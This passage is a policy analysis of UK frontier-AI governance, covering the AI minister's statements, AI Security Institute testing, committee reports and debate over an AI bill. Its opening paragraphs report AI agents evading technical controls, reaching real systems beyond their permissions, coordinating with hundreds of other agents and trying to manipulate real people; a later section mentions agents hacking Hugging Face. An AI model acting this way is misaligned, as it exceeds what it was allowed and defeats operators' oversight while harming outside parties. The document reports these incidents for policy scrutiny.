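He then described incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself in which operators had given agents a task and left them to work for hours or days with little supervision. Some agents got around technical controls, reached real systems they were not meant to reach, or set up channels to coordinate with other agents, in one case hundreds of them over several days. Some tried to get real people to do things the operators had not intended.

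Narayan also gave reasons not to exaggerate the incidents. All of them began in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some test environments were misconfigured and some tasks were impossible. Some models had been told they were in a simulation and kept operating on that basis after they reached the real internet. He said that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" the incidents.

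If so, the body the government relies on for expertise had failed to follow good practice in its own tests. AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) says that AISI's agents had taken "sustained action against real people" during a cyber test. AISI had given them internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. By 1 October it had tightened that access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and it was resuming most of them.

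Narayan's statement listed money and work already under way across government:

- £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a government team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents
- £210 million for the cyber security of public services, and £90 million over three years for the wider economy
- NCSC advice on using AI agents safely, and Cyber Shield, a national system of AI-enabled cyber defence that the NCSC is developing with industry
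- the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require essential services such as health, energy and transport to manage cyber threats

Narayan and the Security Minister would also consider whether cyber security rules and guidance should cover autonomous AI in more detail. The £115 million came from the Defence Investment Plan, and the NCSC leads on much of the rest, so the list is more the government's programme than Narayan's.

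Most of these measures protect possible victims. Yet Narayan acknowledged that the affected organisations had already met their own countries' cyber security standards, which suggests that better compliance would not have been enough. The failures lay with the people running the agents. The statement included no new legal duty for them and no answer to Onwurah's question about voluntary commitments.

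### From testing to defence

At Labour's annual conference later that month, Fortune asked Narayan about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "The risks have only grown, so testing is good but clearly insufficient," he replied (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). He said countries had to "harden and build" their defences. Mohamed had used the word "insufficient" in May about voluntary commitments, but Narayan applied it to testing itself, which left open whether testing should remain voluntary.

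Among the risks, he was "much more focused" on cyber security, followed by the spread of tools that could help with biological or chemical attacks. He was also concerned about models that go beyond their instructions. He took warnings from AI companies' staff seriously but thought the steps needed to turn these problems into an existential threat were "quite significant and severe". This ranking helps explain why his next measures were mainly about cyber attacks.

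Narayan announced them on 12 October, in a speech at Imperial College London and a second statement to Parliament. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), he wrote that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. The government would use frontier AI to strengthen its own cyber defences, set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. The promise of an incident team largely repeated one made in September.

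Some evidence supported the plan to use AI in defence. Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that two pilots had used frontier models to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems. Stan more cautiously called them possible weak spots, and the count does not show how many were serious. Woollacott added that the government was looking at how to identify serious AI incidents and near misses, one of the subjects Onwurah had raised.

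In his speech Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate of four people because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without enforcement. He meant that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. But unlike the factory inspectors, who could enter a mill and enforce an Act of Parliament, AISI needs a company's permission to test its model.

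In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the same afternoon, the AI Security Institute (AISI) confirmed that it did not want such a role and was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It argued that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that dangers now appeared earlier, while companies were still developing a model. It wanted to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. Testing just before release would miss the dangers that concerned AISI most, so it needed to know more about what happens inside the companies, but it still had to ask for their cooperation.

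Eleven days later, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for The House on PoliticsHome, whether AISI was still fit for purpose. Taylor credited AISI with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they developed more powerful agents, but thought it was on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. Cavanaugh and Camilleri were more optimistic, and argued that AISI could depend less on early access by helping to build a British industry of independent AI testers and researching ways to identify and trace AI agents.

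On 3 November Narayan said that a cyber breach was "extremely likely" in both the public and private sectors and that neither was ready. In October he had called a major attack "likely, if not inevitable". Stan (2026) reported in *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'* that he presented AISI as part of the answer and that it had just received an extra £120 million in the budget. The money could help the government understand what attackers' models can do, but other departments and private firms would still have to repair their own systems.

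Later that month, a cyberattack forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that there was evidence AI had assisted the attack, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

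The Prime Minister also quoted a letter that AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had sent him the day before. They were "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Two months earlier, Narayan had ranked cyber attacks well above loss of control among his concerns.

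## Does Narayan want a law for frontier AI?

Narayan has never ruled out a law for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, but by early December 2026 he had not committed the government to one. In December 2025 he declined to discuss future legislation. By October 2026 he was promising to legislate "wherever necessary", but he did not say what would make a law necessary. The Prime Minister wants international principles first, and the government has no timetable for a British bill.

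### The bill Narayan inherited

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Ministers then repeatedly put off the bill. According to press reports in 2025, they did so because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and because Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor as Technology Secretary, had come to prefer a broader bill that would also deal with AI companies' use of copyrighted work.

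When Narayan took office in September 2025, the next step towards the bill was supposed to be a public consultation that autumn. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the consultation had slipped into the new year, "if rumours are to be believed", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The witness also expected the bill to do little about systems such as ChatGPT, which millions of people already used, because the government had said it would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's".

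People who call for an AI bill can therefore mean different things. The manifesto promised a narrow law for a few developers. Many campaigners and parliamentarians want a general law that also covers the AI that employers and councils use.

### Regulation at the point of use

Narayan defended the existing approach on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. He said the "vast majority" of AI should be regulated at the point of use, because the risk arises there and "tractable action is most feasible", according to Parallel Parliament. The same language model can write a menu or screen job applicants, so a regulator that examines only the model has to guess how people will use it. A regulator of lenders can look at an actual lending decision, find out who was responsible and apply rules the lender already knows.

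He cited four areas of existing law:

- data protection law, which governs the use of personal data
- equality law, which prohibits discrimination when an AI system decides who gets a job or credit
- competition law, which covers algorithms that collude to set unfair prices
- the Online Safety Act

Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and specialist equality lawyer, interrupted Narayan to say that she knew of no British cases on the kind of algorithmic bias that worried her, and was not sure the current framework would produce any. Narayan offered to look at any gaps in equality law but said nobody had pointed one out to him yet.

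Russell's doubt was mainly about enforcement. A rejected applicant may have a good legal claim but never learn that software ranked her below other candidates. The Joint Committee on Human Rights later found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often do not know AI is affecting them, and that the systems are too opaque to show why they produced a result. The lack of court cases is therefore weak evidence that equality law is working.

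### Risks that arise before anyone uses a model

Point-of-use regulation works less well for a model that acts beyond its instructions while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they hacked Hugging Face. No sector regulator had a reason to examine the agents. Only after such an attack might the victim sue, or the data protection regulator act if personal data leaked. Parliament did not design any of the four areas of law on Narayan's list to make developers contain an agent during a test or report a near miss.

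On 25 February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system if they found serious risks before its release (transcript, Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Narayan gave one example, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions that organisations must meet before they let software make certain decisions automatically. He said that in most other areas, regulators checked compliance after release.

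Chakrabarti pointed out that medicines need approval before sale and AI does not. Narayan thought AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet" than to medicine. He called AISI's testing before release and enforcement of the law afterwards "an appropriate starting position". Asked whether AISI should have a basis in statute, he said he had seen no reason to change its design but would keep the question under review.

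The government had already made one exception. It was creating an offence aimed at AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material, so that developers could be criminally liable for the model itself. Narayan told the committee that ministers had thought it particularly important to make the law clear in this area. The offence shows that the government will regulate a model directly when the harm is grave and specific. Narayan's phrase "the vast majority" also left room for exceptions. His argument is a good one against a single set of rules for every use of AI, but not against a narrow law for the few companies that build frontier models.

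### From "do not speculate" to "wherever necessary"

In the December 2025 debate, Narayan acknowledged "a great deal of interest" in the government's proposals for cross-sector AI regulation. He then said the government did "not speculate on legislation" and promised only to keep Parliament informed about the timing of any consultation.

In a written answer on 5 March 2026, Narayan said the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps, but nobody appeared to be collecting that evidence systematically. Eight days earlier, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had asked him whether anyone had finished a gap analysis of AI regulation, which her committee's predecessor had requested in 2023. Narayan told her that he had not seen a single review of AI as a whole. His department had looked for gaps in online safety, found one in the treatment of chatbots and asked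 Parliament for a power to close it, but he could not say whether regulators outside his department had done anything similar.

On 20 May the Liberal Democrat technology spokesperson asked Narayan in the Commons, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Narayan replied, without mentioning a bill, that the government had delivered 75% of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and that Britain was "firing on all cylinders" on AI, according to Westminster Brief.

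Pressure for a law grew after the summer incidents. Narayan published an article on AI regulation in the Times in September, and on 16 September Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to him about the government's approach. Byrne seems to have believed that Narayan had sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that he had not, and enclosed the article as a statement of the government's approach. He wrote that the government would examine whether existing institutions and rules needed to change, and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which included a bill, although he did not mention one.

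He was blunter at Labour's conference a few days later, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he based this claim on Britain's lack of the energy and data centres to build such a system, and on copyright law, which made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model of the usual kind there.

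Neither reason holds up well. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Training abroad may avoid even that liability. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Narayan's own growth policy is to build more data centres. Even a real ban on building superintelligence in Britain would not protect the country from a system built in California.

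A few days later, Narayan complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster, according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Doomerism is a dismissive name for the belief that AI will probably end in catastrophe. He wanted the government to find a middle way between doomerism and its optimistic opposite, "boomerism".

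Narayan took a more serious tone in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. "We will use every power at our disposal," he said. "We will legislate wherever necessary." He then said that the government would not "look to law alone" and would also draw on science, technical skill and institutions. He also appealed to developers not to release systems they could not control, but did not make this a requirement.

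Narayan's tone changed far more than his position over these ten months. Promises to legislate "where evidence shows serious gaps" and "wherever necessary" are much the same, and both leave ministers to decide when the condition is met. His view of the danger did change. In February he told the human rights committee that the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park was "a very insular, elite conversation" about "super long-term risk", and he welcomed a move towards harms people were already experiencing. By October he was devoting a whole speech to the security risks of frontier models. Because ministers keep to an agreed line, these statements don't show whether he privately favours a bill.

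### The case for a bill now

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of six MPs and six peers, called for a bill in September 2026. It had taken more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions of oral evidence, including Narayan's. Its main objection to the present system was that the law lets large developers pass liability on to the organisations that use their products, even though those organisations often have less money and are worse placed to find a fault. For example, a small firm that buys software to sort job applications cannot easily check how the developer trained the underlying model.

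The committee recommended a law with obligations that increase with risk. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the law would:

- ban some uses of AI outright, after a public consultation on which ones
- require approval in advance for other high-risk systems
- make companies look for and prevent unacceptable risks to human rights when they design, develop or deploy AI
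- create a single independent AI regulator with the power to punish wrongdoing

Low-risk systems would face few requirements. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said the protections could not wait until "human rights risks become reality". The proposed law would be much bigger than the one in Labour's manifesto, and a new regulator would take time to set up. Many of the harms the committee described, such as biased profiling of prisoners, come from fairly ordinary software, so its evidence supports a general AI law more directly than a law for frontier models.

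Byrne's committee concentrated on frontier AI. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of four large AI companies, then AISI's director and senior officials. The witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) does not include Narayan. The next day Byrne said in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". Narayan had asked developers for the same restraint two days earlier, but Byrne wanted to require it.

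On 18 November the committee published its conclusions in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps. Several of these would matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack:

- AISI has no statutory power to obtain models.
- Controls on how companies train, contain and internally use models before release are insufficient.
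- Companies do not have to report incidents.
- The government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
- Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Byrne's committee proposed a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, alongside targeted rules for known risks. It argued for acting now partly on economic grounds, saying that people and firms will not adopt AI they do not trust and that incidents such as the summer's had damaged that trust. Seven of the committee's 11 members are Labour MPs, so much of the pressure to legislate comes from the government's own party.

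Anneliese Dodds, who asked in May whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, is also a Labour MP. Narayan had already singled her out in the December debate for her interest in cross-sector AI regulation.

### The case for waiting

The government has three main arguments. The first is that AI models cross borders. In his October speech Narayan said that developers were distributing increasingly capable models openly, which made it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island". Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and no British regulator can recall the copies. Byrne's committee accepted much of this, noting that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction, and that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight ones.

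The argument is strong for models already in circulation, but weaker for those that companies sell to British customers as a service. Britain can set conditions for companies that want access to its market, as it already does under the Online Safety Act.

On 30 November, Burnham indicated to MPs that countries should agree common principles before Britain passed further laws, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A shared standard would spare companies from following different rules in each country and reduce the risk that developers avoid Britain. But waiting for one would delay further British laws and make Britain depend on governments that may not want an agreement. Byrne's committee also wanted an international convention, but in addition to domestic law, because it thought no single approach would be enough.

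Narayan's third argument is that a law achieves little without people who can enforce it, and in October he gave the factory laws of the early 19th century as an example. An understaffed regulator would struggle with frontier AI. But AISI already has the specialists and lacks legal authority, so by late 2026 his argument supported giving it powers more than it supported waiting.

Narayan also worries that fixed rules go out of date. He told the human rights committee in February that "static forms of regulation" might not suit the direction AI was taking. Byrne's committee agreed that regulation had to become more flexible. A bill could provide that flexibility by setting general duties and leaving technical details to standards that AISI updates.

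In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of the existing specialist regulators, Business Quarter reported. Narayan had taken essentially the same position in Westminster Hall almost a year earlier.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham had been preparing the international plan since September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to help negotiate an agreement on AI. Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker.

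He gave details on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He wanted the day to be "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI's directors had also told him in their letter that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. Burnham called this a "dangerous tipping point" and said humans must always keep control of AI systems.

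The agreement he hopes for, the Manchester Compact, would have four parts, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI is a force for good, in fields such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

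AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Byrne noted that his committee's report had already set out many of these principles. The committee wanted Parliament to close gaps at home on two of them, incident reporting and independent checks. Britain is therefore asking other countries to agree to safeguards that it does not yet require by law. G20 agreements are not normally legally binding, so even with a successful compact, Britain would probably need a law to make companies comply.

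Burnham also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers could use the bill to add further requirements, but Burnham acknowledged that it did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. Its reporting duty applies to organisations that suffer an attack, so it would not make an AI company disclose that its own agent had escaped from a test.

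Later that week, Narayan suggested that he was worried AI could lead to human extinction, as Lynch (2026) reported on 2 December in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. Two months earlier, he had complained about doomerism and doubted that current problems would easily turn into an existential threat. The two views are compatible, since an unlikely disaster may still be worth worrying about, but he was now emphasising the worry.

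Burnham hopes to agree the compact at the G20 summit in November 2027. If the government waits until then to introduce a bill, the law is unlikely to take effect before 2028, four years after Labour's manifesto. Burnham has conceded that AI may advance too quickly for that timetable, and that governments may have to start putting safeguards in place before the summit.
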